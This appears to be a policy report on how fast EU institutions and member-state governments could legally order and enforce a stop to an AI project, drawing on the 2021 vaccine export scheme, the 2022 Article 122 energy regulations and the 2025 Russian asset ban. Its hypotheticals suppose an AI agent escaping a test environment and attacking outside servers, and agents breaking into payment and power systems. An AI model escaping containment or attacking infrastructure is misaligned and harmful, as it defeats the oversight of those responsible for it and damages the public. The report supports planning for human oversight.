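# How fast the EU and its member states could act to stop an AI project in a crisis

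## Who can order a stop in Europe, and how speed is measured

Authorities of both the European Union and its 27 member states can issue a stop order, a legally binding decision that forbids or suspends an activity. The EU's institutions make and apply law for all member states, while each state keeps its own government, police, courts and regulators. Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) project in Europe has to stop this week because a model in training or already in use has begun to do serious harm. An authority must have the legal power to order the company running the project to stop, and that authority or another must be able to enforce the order if the company does not comply.

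In past emergencies, European authorities have restricted vaccine exports, closed factories, taken over a failing bank, grounded aircraft and blocked online services. The dates of those decisions are public and give some indication of how long it might take to stop an AI project. Interpreting them requires knowing which authority holds which power and when to start counting.

### The authorities and their instruments

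| Authority | What it can sign | What it needs first | Where the order applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, the EU's executive | Decisions that bind named companies or governments; implementing regulations that bind everyone | An existing EU law that gives the Commission this power | Whole EU |
| Council of the EU, where national ministers vote | Emergency economic measures under Article 122 | A Commission proposal and a qualified majority | Whole EU |
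| EU agencies | For a few of them, binding decisions in one technical field | An existing EU law that gives the agency this power | Whole EU |
| National government | Decree-laws, ministerial orders, police measures | A power in the national constitution or in statute | One country |
| Independent national regulator | Bans, suspensions and fines in its own field | A national or EU law that gives the regulator this power | Usually one country |

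An implementing regulation is a binding act that the Commission adopts under powers an existing law gives it. Most EU agencies only advise, but the aviation safety agency can ground aircraft and the Single Resolution Board can decide what happens to a failing bank. No EU agency has comparable powers over AI. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, gives the Commission powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. These are models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The AI Office, a Commission department, supervises these providers, and a binding order against one of them would be a Commission decision.

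A decree-law is a government act with the force of statute that applies at once and lapses unless parliament confirms it. Italy's constitution gives parliament 60 days to do so, and Spain's gives it 30. Germany has no decree-laws, and its federal government can issue binding regulations only where a statute authorises it to. A ministerial order is narrower, since a single minister signs it under an existing law, such as one on public health or civil protection. Police measures are narrower still and usually concern one place or one danger, as when officers close a building.

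A data protection authority can ban a company from processing personal data, but a minister cannot order such a ban because the authority is independent. Member states set up most regulators themselves. *Inconsistent administrative enforcement of EU law at Member State level* (Jancewicz, Van Cleynenbreugel and Bois, 2024) notes that member states implement and enforce EU law in all but exceptional cases. It adds that they can still choose which authorities do this and what powers those authorities have, although EU law now often shapes these choices.

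### Why Brussels needs a power in advance

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*) allows the EU to act only within the competences that the member states have conferred on it. All other competences remain with the member states. According to a note on Lexis+, a legal publisher's database, Article 13 similarly limits each EU institution to the powers that the treaties give it. The Commission therefore cannot order a stop merely because the situation is grave and nobody else has acted. It must name the article of law that gives it the power to issue the order.

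The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this limit in October 2000, in a case that Germany had brought against the European Parliament and the Council over a law for the EU's internal market. According to CVCE's *The legality of acts*, a page from a Luxembourg archive on European integration, the judges held that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate that market, only the powers specifically conferred on it.

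Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the EU to act where the treaties give it no specific power, if the measure serves a treaty objective. But the Council must vote unanimously and the European Parliament must consent, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. A single government could therefore block a stop order, so the article is of little use in an emergency that unfolds over days.

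Article 122 of the same treaty is more promising because it lets the Council act without an earlier law. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, Mańko's 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the procedure for the article's first paragraph. The Commission proposes a measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, meaning 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU population. Parliament has no vote. Its rules of procedure let it ask the Commission President to explain the choice of Article 122, but the explanation may come after the proposal. A budgetary check can take up to two months, but it applies only to measures with appreciable costs for the EU budget, and an order to stop an AI project should cost the budget little.

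The subject matter of an AI stop order might put it outside Article 122. The text on EUR-Lex covers "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular where severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products. Mańko reports that the Council's own lawyers read this as requiring measures to be economic in nature and temporary. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing in a private capacity, has argued for a wider reading that includes non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A ban on training a dangerous model would fit the wider reading far more easily. In 1972 the Court found that the predecessor of Article 122 gave the Council wide discretion, but it has not ruled on anything resembling an AI stop order, so a Council regulation of this sort would carry real legal risk.

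The Commission has become more willing to propose measures under the article. It made 14 such proposals between 2020 and 2023, compared with five between 2010 and 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, an activity report on the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

### Who carries the order out

The Commission has no police of its own. It can fine a company, and the threat of a fine may be enough for a firm with large sales in Europe. If the company still refuses to stop, officials from a member state have to enter the data centre. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* lists maintaining law and order among the essential functions of the state, and describes national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

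The Commission also depends on member states in competition law, where its powers over companies are oldest. Under Article 105 TFEU, it investigates suspected infringements with the assistance of national authorities. If an infringement continues, the Commission may authorise member states to take the measures needed to remedy the situation. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to take any appropriate measure to fulfil obligations that result from the acts of EU institutions. But this duty has no deadline, and the Commission does not control how soon national officers arrive.

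A national government needs a legal basis too, but a very general power to avert danger to the public may be enough, even one that long predates large AI models. The government also commands, or can call on, the people who enforce the order, which is the main reason to expect a national order to take effect sooner once a minister has decided to issue it.

The weakness of a national order is that it binds only within one country, and a company that rents computing capacity in several countries may be able to move the work to another. EU law also limits a government's freedom to act. Where the EU has already harmonised rules under Article 114 TFEU, a member state that wants stricter ones must justify them on limited grounds, such as new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment. It must also notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject them. The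 same article provides for safeguard clauses, which let member states take provisional measures subject to an EU check. A government has a stronger case for acting alone if it treats an AI incident as a matter of national security. However, the Court of Justice has held that invoking national security is not enough on its own to set EU law aside.

### When the clock starts and when it stops

We compare these authorities on two measures, both in days or hours from the trigger, which is the event or disclosure from which we count. Time to order ends with a binding decision. Time to effect ends when the activity has actually stopped. A press statement, a warning letter or a political agreement among ministers does not count as an order, because a company may lawfully ignore it.

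Time to effect is usually the longer of the two, since the company has to receive the order and act on it, and the order may set a later date for compliance. It is sometimes shorter, because a company that expects an order may stop before anyone signs it.

The measured speed of a response depends on which event is chosen as the trigger. In an invented case, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) breaks out of a company's test environment on 1 June and begins to attack outside servers. The company notices on 4 June and tells the Commission the same day. The ministry in the country where the servers stand learns of the attack from a newspaper on 10 June. The Commission signs a decision on 11 June, and the minister signs an order on 12 June.

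| Trigger | Commission's time to order | Ministry's time to order |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins (1 June) | 10 days | 11 days |
| The company notices (4 June) | 7 days | 8 days |
| The authority itself finds out (4 June for the Commission, 10 June for the ministry) | 7 days | 2 days |

The Commission is a day faster if the count starts at the attack, but the ministry is more than three times as fast if it starts when each authority found out. If police shut the servers down on 14 June, the time to effect is 13 days for the people whose systems were under attack, but only four days if counted from the newspaper article.

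Both counts are valid. The first measures how long the harm went on, including the days when no official could have known about it, and the last measures how quickly an authority acts once it has the facts. The difference is likely to be large for AI, because a developer can know about an incident inside its own systems well before any regulator does. A figure for speed therefore means little without its starting point, and the speeds of two authorities can be compared only when both counts start from the same kind of event.

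The record should also show whether the order later survived in court. Companies and governments can ask the EU courts to annul an EU act, and Mańko lists the wrong legal basis and a failure to follow the prescribed procedure among the grounds. Challenges to national orders go to national courts. A challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the act, so an unlawful order may still stop a project for months, although judges can suspend it while they consider the case. But if a court struck down a government's last emergency order, that government will probably take longer over the next one.

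### How long ordinary law-making takes

For comparison, in the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text, in up to three readings. The European Parliament's activity report gives an average of 20 months from proposal to signature for the 2019–2024 term, the last complete one. Without the files that Parliament treated as urgent, the average was 24 months. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives a lower figure, 17 months, because it covers only laws agreed at first reading. Neither count includes the time the Commission takes to draft its proposal or the wait between signature and the day the law begins to apply, so the time from a trigger to a law that applies would be longer.

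The procedure can run much faster. Parliament applied its urgent procedure to 61 files in that term, and these took 1.7 months on average. Parliament and the Council settled 118 of 415 files without trilogues, their usual closed-door negotiations with the Commission, up from 28 of 401 in the term before. More frequent use of the urgent procedure is one reason for the rise, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). A law to speed up ammunition production took 78 days, from proposal on 3 May 2023 to signature on 20 July. A law on a capital increase for the European Investment Fund took 37 days in late 2020 under a separate simplified procedure.

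These laws are poor models for a stop order. The investment fund law passed Parliament without amendments, by 652 votes to 30, and Parliament's report describes the urgent procedure as suited to uncontroversial files. A law aimed at a leading AI company would probably meet organised opposition. Even 37 days would be far too long if a project had to stop within a week.

The emergency routes are quicker largely because much of the legislative work is already done. When the Commission signs an implementing regulation within days, it uses a power that Parliament and the Council agreed on earlier, often after a year or more of negotiation. If legislators did not foresee the activity to be stopped, they still have to spend that time negotiating a power that covers it.

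### What a handful of cases can show

The past emergencies below were chosen because each had a clear trigger, an order with a known date and, in most cases, a visible effect. This selection favours fast responses, because it leaves out emergencies in which officials hesitated for months and signed nothing, or in which lawyers concluded that the authority lacked the power to act. A decision within hours shows that a European authority can act that fast when the facts, the legal basis and the political will are all present, but not how often they are. An average over these cases would therefore not reliably predict how fast authorities would act in the next crisis.

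## The vaccine export authorisation of January 2021

In January 2021 the European Commission adopted a binding restriction on vaccine exports eight days after a supplier warned of a shortfall. The Commission had bought COVID-19 vaccines for all member states through advance purchase agreements, under which the EU paid part of a manufacturer's costs up front in return for the right to a set number of doses. A shortfall at one company therefore affected all 27 governments.

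### Eight days from warning to order

On Friday 22 January, AstraZeneca, the British-Swedish maker of one of these vaccines, told EU officials that it would cut its first-quarter deliveries by 60%, to 31 million doses, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca to cut EU's COVID-19 vaccine deliveries by 60% in first quarter* (2021). In a statement, the company blamed reduced yields at a manufacturing site in its European supply chain (RNZ, *Countries threaten to sue as EU Covid vaccine woes increase*). The count starts with this disclosure, although AstraZeneca presumably knew about the reduced yields earlier.

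Over the weekend, Health Commissioner Stella Kyriakides sent AstraZeneca a letter with questions. On Monday 25 January, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen telephoned the company's chief executive, as Agence Europe's *European Commission castigates delays in delivery of Covid-19 vaccines* reports. The same day, the Commission and the member states questioned the company in their joint steering board. In *Press statement by Commissioner Kyriakides on vaccine deliveries*, Kyriakides called the answers unsatisfactory and announced that vaccine makers would have to give early notice of any export outside the EU.

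On Tuesday a spokesman promised a text by the end of the week and described the plan as monitoring, not a ban, according to Agence Europe's *Delay in delivery of Covid-19 vaccines in EU*. By Thursday officials were speaking of an authorisation that companies would need before each export and that authorities could refuse, according to the timeline in The Journal's *How the EU provoked anger in Ireland and the UK*. Belgian health officials inspected a plant that produced AstraZeneca's vaccine the same day, at the Commission's request.

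The result was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), which prohibited exports of COVID-19 vaccines and their active substances without an authorisation. It is dated 29 January, but the Commission probably adopted it on the 30th. The European Commission's *Commission statement on the vaccine export authorisation scheme* (2021), issued on the evening of the 29th, said the adoption would take place "tomorrow", and the text that extended the scheme in March gives 30 January as the date. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, and entered into force on Saturday 30 January, eight days after AstraZeneca's warning and five after Kyriakides's announcement.

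The five days between announcement and order gave exporters time to ship what they could. The regulation could not recall doses that had already left, but it required manufacturers to report their exports from the previous three months. The law firm Covington's *EU Adopts Export Authorization Scheme for COVID-19 Vaccines and Their Active Substances* (2021) explains that a company that failed to report them risked being refused authorisation.

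### A power that was already on the books

The Commission already had the power it needed under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015), which sets common rules for exports from the EU. Exports are unrestricted in principle, but Article 5 lets the Commission require an authorisation to export a product to prevent or remedy a critical shortage of essential goods. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or at the request of a member state, in which case it must decide within five working days.

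Normally a committee of national representatives gives its opinion on the Commission's draft before the Commission adopts it. In urgent cases the Commission can adopt the measure first and consult the committee afterwards, as it did in January 2021. The emergency procedure lets it "act fast before the Member States are formally consulted", according to a Commission briefing reprinted in EUbusiness' *Transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). Governments knew of the plan because they sat on the steering board that had discussed it on Monday, but they had no formal vote on the text before it became law.

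The 2015 law balances this freedom with a time limit. The Commission must decide within 12 working days after the measure takes effect whether to propose a longer-lasting one, and the measure lapses after six weeks if nothing replaces it. Goods already on their way to the EU's border are exempt.

The power in Article 5 was at least 11 years old when the Commission used it against the vaccine shortage. The 2015 regulation codified older law, and its correlation table matches Article 5 to an article in a 2009 regulation. In a letter of 27 January that Chalmers reported for Reuters, European Council President Charles Michel urged the EU to consider all legal means under the treaties if talks with the companies failed. The Commission did not need to act directly under the treaties because an export restriction was enough for its purpose.

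This power covers only products that leave the EU during a shortage. The Commission could not have used it to close a vaccine factory or to stop a company from training an AI model.

The emergency scheme was initially limited to six weeks but lasted 11 months. On 11 March the Commission adopted a successor to the first regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), under Article 6 of the 2015 law, this time with the committee's opinion. It took effect on 13 March, just as the first regulation expired, and ran until 30 June. The Commission then extended the scheme to the end of September and again to the end of December. It let the scheme lapse on 31 December 2021 and replaced it with a system that only monitored exports, according to *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

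### The Northern Ireland clause

The haste of that week led to a serious mistake over Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, but a protocol to the Brexit withdrawal agreement keeps it in the EU's single market for goods, so that its border with Ireland can stay free of customs checks. Article 16, a safeguard clause, allows either side to suspend parts of the protocol that cause serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties.

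On Friday 29 January the Commission published a draft of the export regulation that relied on this clause. Under the draft, vaccines sent from the EU to Northern Ireland would have counted as exports and needed authorisation. The Commission worried that suppliers could get around the controls by sending vaccines through Northern Ireland to the rest of the United Kingdom, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit & Beyond Newsletter* (2021), which reprints the passage.

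News of the clause broke at about 5.30 pm. All five main parties in Northern Ireland condemned the clause, and the British and Irish prime ministers raised it with von der Leyen. The Commission backed down at 10.45 pm, a little over five hours later. The final regulation applies no export controls to Northern Ireland, though companies are still asked how many doses they have distributed there.

Neither the Irish nor the British government had received any warning. Mairead McGuinness, the Irish commissioner, had not heard of the plan either, and many of her fellow commissioners were presented with a decision already made, according to Agence Europe's *Export of Covid-19 vaccines, European Commission admits a “mistake”*. The Commission employed people who had negotiated the Irish parts of the Brexit deal, but BBC's *EU vaccine export row* reports that those with special knowledge of Ireland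 were either not consulted or not listened to.

The urgency procedure probably made this problem more likely. If the committee of national representatives had met first, an Irish official could have read the draft and objected. The Commission skipped that step to save time, and its internal checks did not catch the problem before publication.

The clause never became binding, and removing it delayed the rest of the regulation by a day at most. The political damage lasted longer. Unionist politicians, who want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, called on the UK government to use Article 16 itself or to replace the protocol. The Centre for European Reform's *It takes two to tango* (2021) argued that the Commission had brought into question the sustainability of the protocol, which had then been in full operation for four weeks.

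The Commission corrected the error quickly because it had published the draft before adopting it, which gave the people affected a chance to protest. It might not publish an order against a single AI company in advance, since a warning would give the company time to move its work elsewhere. A mistake in such an order would then be discovered only after the order had taken effect.

### Who decided on each shipment

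The Commission wrote the rules, but national authorities ran the scheme. A company that wanted to export vaccines applied to the member state where it had made them. The national authority had two working days from receiving a complete application to send the Commission a draft decision, with two more in exceptional cases. If the Commission disagreed, it had one working day to issue an opinion, which the national authority had to follow. Exporters had to produce the authorisation when they declared the goods to customs, so the Commission did not need its own officers at the border.

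The first refusal came from Italy. On Wednesday 24 February, AstraZeneca asked to export 250,700 doses to Australia, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca* (2021). Italy had granted the company's earlier requests, which covered small samples for research. But this time the ministry consulted the other competent Italian authorities, all of which opposed the export, and on Friday it proposed a refusal to the Commission. It argued that Australia was not a vulnerable country, that the EU and Italy were short of vaccine, and that the shipment was large compared with what AstraZeneca had supplied until then. The Commission agreed, and AstraZeneca received the refusal on Tuesday 2 March, six days after it had applied.

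That was 39 days after AstraZeneca's original warning and 31 days after the regulation entered into force. The time to effect depends on which effect is measured. From day eight, every covered shipment had to wait for permission, and exporting without it was illegal. On day 39, an authority first used the scheme to keep a shipment in the EU permanently.

Refusals remained extremely rare, as the running totals show. February's figures come from Reuters, March's from the European Commission's *Commission extends transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), April's from The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*, and October's from the EEAS's *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021).

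| From 30 January 2021 until | Requests granted | Doses | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 37 | not given | 0 |
| 11 March | 249 | 34 million | 1 |
| 7 April | 531 | 80 million | 1 |
| 12 October | more than 2,700 | 832 million | 1 |

The Commission tightened the rules on 24 March, but the Italian refusal was still the only one by October. The doses Italy held back equalled about half a percent of the roughly 46 million that AstraZeneca had cut from its first-quarter deliveries, so refusals alone did almost nothing for the EU's supply.

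The number of refusals may understate the scheme's influence, however, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply. An EU official told Reuters in February that exports since the end of January had consisted only of vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. AstraZeneca may have held back because of the scheme, or it may have had nothing to ship, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

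Under the authorisation scheme, exports were illegal until an authority approved them, so the Australian shipment stayed in Italy while officials deliberated. An emergency order against an AI project might not have this advantage. If a model is already running and nobody needs a licence to run it, it will keep running, and may cause harm, until an authority signs an order to stop it.

### Protective equipment in March 2020

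National governments had acted before the Commission in an earlier shortage. In the first days of March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Europe, France requisitioned stocks of face masks and Germany banned exports of medical protective equipment. About ten days later, the Commission required an authorisation for exports of protective equipment from the EU. Its Implementing Regulation 2020/402 was dated 14 March and published the next day, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/479*.

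Both the Commission and the member states had the legal power to act at the start of March, so a lack of power does not explain the delay. Article 5 of the 2015 law was available to the Commission throughout, and Article 10 leaves member states free to restrict exports on grounds such as public health. Two national governments acted before the Commission did.

But this does not show that the Commission is generally ten days slower. The mask shortage built up gradually and at different times in different countries, so there was no single event, like AstraZeneca's warning, from which to start both counts. The national measures may also have been part of what prompted the Commission to act. When one member state keeps its masks at home, hospitals in others lose a supplier, which is a problem for the whole EU. The Commission acted ten days after the national orders, which is not far from the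 eight days it needed for vaccines.

The gap had largely closed by January 2021. Belgium was the only member state that had notified its own emergency measure by 29 January, and the Commission strongly discouraged others from doing the same. EU officials could also work from the March 2020 regulation, which has the same title as the vaccine regulation and uses the same kind of authorisation.

A more important difference may be who knew about the problem first. The Commission had signed the vaccine contracts and heard about the shortfall directly from the company. In March 2020, hospitals short of masks would have turned to their own health ministries, which had the information and a strong reason to act before Brussels did.

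## The Article 122 energy regulations of 2022

The Commission could restrict vaccine exports on its own because a 2015 law gave it that power. It had no comparable power over energy companies when gas and electricity prices reached record levels in 2022. It therefore proposed emergency regulations under Article 122(1), and the Council adopted five of them between August and December. The quickest took just over two weeks from proposal to adoption.

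### From proposal to regulation

Under Article 122 the Council votes by qualified majority on a Commission proposal. *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures* (2022), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the Council must be unanimous to change that proposal against the Commission's will. A majority that wants a different text has to persuade the Commission to revise its draft. Ministers could therefore turn a mild proposal on AI into a stop order over the Commission's objection only if all 27 governments agreed.

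Parliament has no vote. *EU emergency measures in energy law* (Storr and Wallner, 2023) adds that the Council need not consult Parliament beforehand or report to it afterwards. The Commission must inform Parliament, national parliaments and two advisory bodies of its proposal, but it does not have to wait for their views. Before the Treaty of Nice amended the rules, the Council needed unanimity to adopt a measure.

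### The record of 2022

The table shows the time elapsed from two triggers, the Commission's proposal and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The adoption dates and votes come from Storr and Wallner.

| Regulation | Main content | Proposed | Adopted | Time from proposal | Days from invasion | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1369 | Lower gas use | July | 5 August | just over two weeks | 162 | Hungary, Poland |
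| 2022/1854 | Cap on electricity revenues, levy on fossil fuel profits | 14 September | 6 October | 22 days | 224 | Poland, Slovakia |
| 2022/2576 | Joint gas purchasing, sharing of gas in an emergency | 18 October | 19 December | 62 days | 298 | none |
| 2022/2577 | Faster permits for renewable energy | November | 22 December | about six weeks | 301 | Hungary |
| 2022/2578 | Cap on gas prices | November | 22 December | about a month | 301 | Hungary |

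The Council adopted the first regulation quickly, partly because its target of using 15% less gas between August 2022 and March 2023 was voluntary at first. If supplies failed badly, the Council could declare a "Union alert" and make the reduction compulsory. Governments thus agreed on a binding duty in August without having to impose it. A further regulation in March 2023 extended the arrangement for a year.

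The second regulation imposed substantial costs on companies. It capped the revenue of many electricity producers at €180 per megawatt-hour and required governments to pass the surplus on to customers. Companies in oil, gas, coal and refining had to pay a "solidarity contribution" of at least 33% on profits more than 20% above their recent average. The Commission expected the cap to raise up to €117 billion a year and the contribution to raise about €25 billion, according to its briefing in EUbusiness, *Emergency intervention to address high energy prices* (2022).

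Ministers agreed on these measures before the end of September, as The Irish Times' *Exxon sues EU in move to block new windfall tax on oil companies* (2022) reports. According to Vovk's *The uncertainty regarding the price cap levy of Regulation 2022* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 8 October, 24 days after the Commission proposed it. But the Commission's draft gave governments until 1 December, 78 days after the proposal, to apply the electricity measures. The levy fell on annual profits, so governments could not calculate it until companies had closed their books.

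The gas price cap was adopted about a month after its formal proposal, faster than the joint purchasing regulation. But the Commission had been slow to propose a cap. It was initially reluctant to interfere with market forces and feared that holding down prices would hinder its climate goals, according to a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. Governments also disagreed about the cap, with Austria and the Netherlands abstaining in the final vote and Hungary voting against.

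The design of the cap reflects these doubts. It would take effect only if, for three days, the main European gas price stayed above €180 per megawatt-hour and at least €35 above a reference price. The Commission could suspend it if it caused harm. The cap took months of argument to agree, but when HSF Kramer wrote its note, prices had remained well below the threshold and the cap had not had any significant impact on the market.

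The Council adopted the last three regulations within four days of each other, which suggests that governments negotiated them as a package. If so, part of the 62 days that the joint purchasing regulation took was spent waiting for agreement on the price cap. An AI stop order could face similar delays if governments tied it to other demands, such as compensation for the company or money for their own AI industry.

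All these times are much longer when counted from the start of the crisis. Energy prices began to rise in the summer of 2021, as economies recovered from the pandemic. The Commission first responded in October 2021, with guidance on what governments could do under existing rules. The first binding Article 122 regulation came about ten months after that guidance, and the price cap more than 14 months after. The Commission took most of a year to make a proposal, which the Council then decided on within weeks.

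A sudden AI incident would probably shorten that earlier phase. Energy prices rose over months, and officials could reasonably hope they would fall again. But if AI capabilities or damage grew gradually, the Commission might wait in the same way, and the procedure's speed would help little.

### What governments did alone

Some governments acted well before the Council. In mid-September 2021, a year before the Commission proposed its own revenue cap, Spain's government used a decree-law to recover part of the extra revenue that power plants burning no gas had earned from high gas prices. Italy's government taxed energy companies' extra profits by decree-law in March 2022, about six months before the Commission proposed its levy on fossil fuel companies.

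Germany's economy ministry put Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, under the control of the federal network regulator on 4 April 2022, days after its owner announced that it was giving up the company.

Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley see a similar pattern across the crises since 2008. They write in *EU Emergency* that member states sometimes began by trying to "go it alone", but that the solution always came from the EU in the end. They work or worked for the Commission's legal service, so they may be inclined to credit Brussels.

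Governments that acted alone still faced legal challenges. Romania introduced a levy on electricity producers by emergency order in 2022. A company argued that the levy infringed EU law, and a Bucharest court referred the question to the Court of Justice, according to VATupdate's summary of the case. According to the Italian Constitutional Court's *Ordinanza n 21 2025* (2025), a court in Italy argued that a national provision conflicted with the Council's regulation on energy prices because the regulation specifies which companies have to pay.

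National governments were again quicker to adopt measures in 2026. European gas prices rose more than 70% after the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February, according to GDN Online's *EU may revive 2022 energy crisis measures*. IR Insider's *EU Warns Energy Crisis Will Outlast the War in Iran* reports that the EU's energy commissioner said the EU was considering reviving its 2022 measures, including the price cap and the windfall tax. On 22 April, 53 days into the war, the European Commission published *AccelerateEU* (2026), a non-binding policy paper known as a communication.

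OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported that by early May member states had responded mainly with ad hoc national measures to limit price rises, and warned that these could increase demand for energy. Such measures can also leave neighbouring countries short, as with masks in 2020, but they reduce each government's need to wait for the EU to act.

### From energy to defence and frozen assets

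The Council has since used Article 122 beyond energy supply. On 19 March 2025 the Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a scheme of EU loans for defence equipment. The Council adopted it on 27 May, 69 days later. Because SAFE affected the EU budget, representatives of Parliament and the Council met on 8 April and 21 May to examine the costs, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

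The Council moved much faster in December 2025, when it prohibited transfers of the Russian central bank's assets. The EU had frozen these assets in 2022 through sanctions that lapsed unless all 27 governments renewed them every six months, so any one government could have released the money. In early December, the Commission proposed a ban under Article 122 so that a qualified majority could keep the assets frozen. On 11 December, ambassadors agreed on an updated text and began a written vote, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). The Council adopted the regulation the next day.

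The written vote saved time because ministers did not have to meet. Governments send in their votes, and the measure passes once enough of them vote yes (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). All member states must first agree to use the written procedure, including any that intend to vote against the measure. A government that opposed an AI stop order could therefore insist on a meeting, although this would probably delay the decision by days at most.

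The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) is also the closest precedent in substance for an AI stop order. It directly prohibits an activity, whereas the energy levy left national governments to collect the money. Nobody may transfer the central bank's assets, directly or indirectly, and the institutions that hold them must manage the resulting cash separately. Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium, holds most of the assets. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 13 December and entered into force the next day.

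The figure of about ten days from proposal to adoption still overstates how fast the EU could stop an AI project. The assets had been frozen for more than three years, everyone knew where they were, and governments had already been debating what to do with them. The Council was keeping an existing prohibition in place. In an AI crisis, officials would first have to find out what was happening inside a company, and then stop something that was still running.

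### The dispute over its limits

To use Article 122, the Council had to present a security problem as an economic one. In the regulation's preamble, it argued that Russia would spend any money it recovered on the war and on sabotage, drone flights and cyberattacks in the EU. It said these would disrupt business, add to uncertainty and force governments to spend more. The Council also cited lost economic growth since the invasion and the cost of hosting Ukrainian refugees.

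Lawyers have contested this reasoning. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the ban mainly serves foreign policy aims and exceeds the powers that member states gave the EU. In an earlier piece on the energy measures, HSF Kramer set out a case for reading Article 122 narrowly, so that the Council may require governments to help one another in a shortage but may not impose obligations on individuals or companies.

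Court rulings offer some support for a narrow reading. In *Pringle*, a 2012 case about rescue funds for euro countries, the Court of Justice held that Article 122(1) was not an appropriate basis for financial assistance to governments in severe financial difficulty. It later held that the article does not cover measures aimed mainly at easing a state's debts. Neither ruling concerned an order against a company. Germany's Constitutional Court said in December 2022 that Article 122 should be interpreted narrowly, but it accepted the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which was partly based on that article.

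The argument for a wider reading of Article 122 starts with its text, which gives a supply shortage as only one example. Storr and Wallner conclude that other serious economic problems can justify action too. They also reject the idea that the Council needs the consent of the governments affected, because the treaty provides for majority voting. The legal scholar Merijn Chamon argues in Verfassungsblog's *The rise of Article 122 TFEU* (2023) that a flexible reading is permissible, even if lawyers used to read the article more strictly. Chamon also reports the opposing fear that Article 122 could become a "super competence" without effective democratic scrutiny.

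The wider reading matches the Council's practice. The Council has imposed a levy on oil companies and a transfer ban on financial institutions, and the governments in the majority have accepted both. But practice cannot determine what the treaty allows. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta reportedly stated in December 2025 that the transfer ban should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. They could cite that statement against a proposal to halt an AI project on security grounds.

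The courts have been slow to rule on whether the regulations are valid. ExxonMobil challenged the energy levy in December 2022, and its case was still pending three years later. Poland challenged the gas regulation but withdrew. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearings* lists a hearing for 9 June 2026, three years and eight months after the Council adopted the regulation behind the levy. It covers cases from Belgium, Ireland and Italy, in which Irish energy companies contest that regulation's validity.

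Parliament has brought a more direct challenge, against SAFE. According to the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that the scheme is industrial policy, which belongs under another treaty article, and that the Council didn't adequately explain its choice of Article 122. The Commission maintains that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate" basis, Eunews reports. The Court will probably uphold SAFE, according to an analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, but Finabel (2026) considers that the case shows how fragile the EU's powers over defence and crisis response are. Parliament asked the Court to leave SAFE in effect until it rules.

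Some critics would keep the fast procedure and add a check afterwards. Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, proposes in *Navigating the gap between efficiency and transparency with the EU's emergency powers* (2024) that the Commission explain any use of Article 122 to Parliament within 24 hours. Measures that last longer than a month would need Parliament's approval. Neither rule would delay the initial decision, but an AI stop order might lapse after a month if Parliament were divided.

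### Could Article 122 halt AI training?

Storr and Wallner identify four conditions for using Article 122(1). There must be serious economic difficulties, the measure must be appropriate to them, its aims must relate to the cause of the difficulties, and the matter must be too urgent for ordinary law-making. An AI stop order could meet all four in some circumstances.

Suppose AI agents have broken into European payment systems and power companies, and the model behind them is still running. The economic damage is serious and has an identifiable cause, which switching off the model would address. Nobody could wait 20 months for an ordinary law. The link between a shutdown order and the harm is arguably clearer here than in the asset regulation, where the Council had to predict how Russia would spend its money.

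The case is much weaker if a model is still in training and has harmed nobody. The Council can act on a threat, and in August 2022 it relied partly on a "significant risk" that Russia would stop all gas deliveries. But by then Russia had already reduced deliveries, and prices had risen sharply. If researchers warned that a new model may escape control, there would be no comparable economic damage yet. The Council could point to the losses an escape might cause, but almost any danger threatens the economy in some way. If judges accepted that argument, the words "appropriate to the economic situation" would hardly limit the Council.

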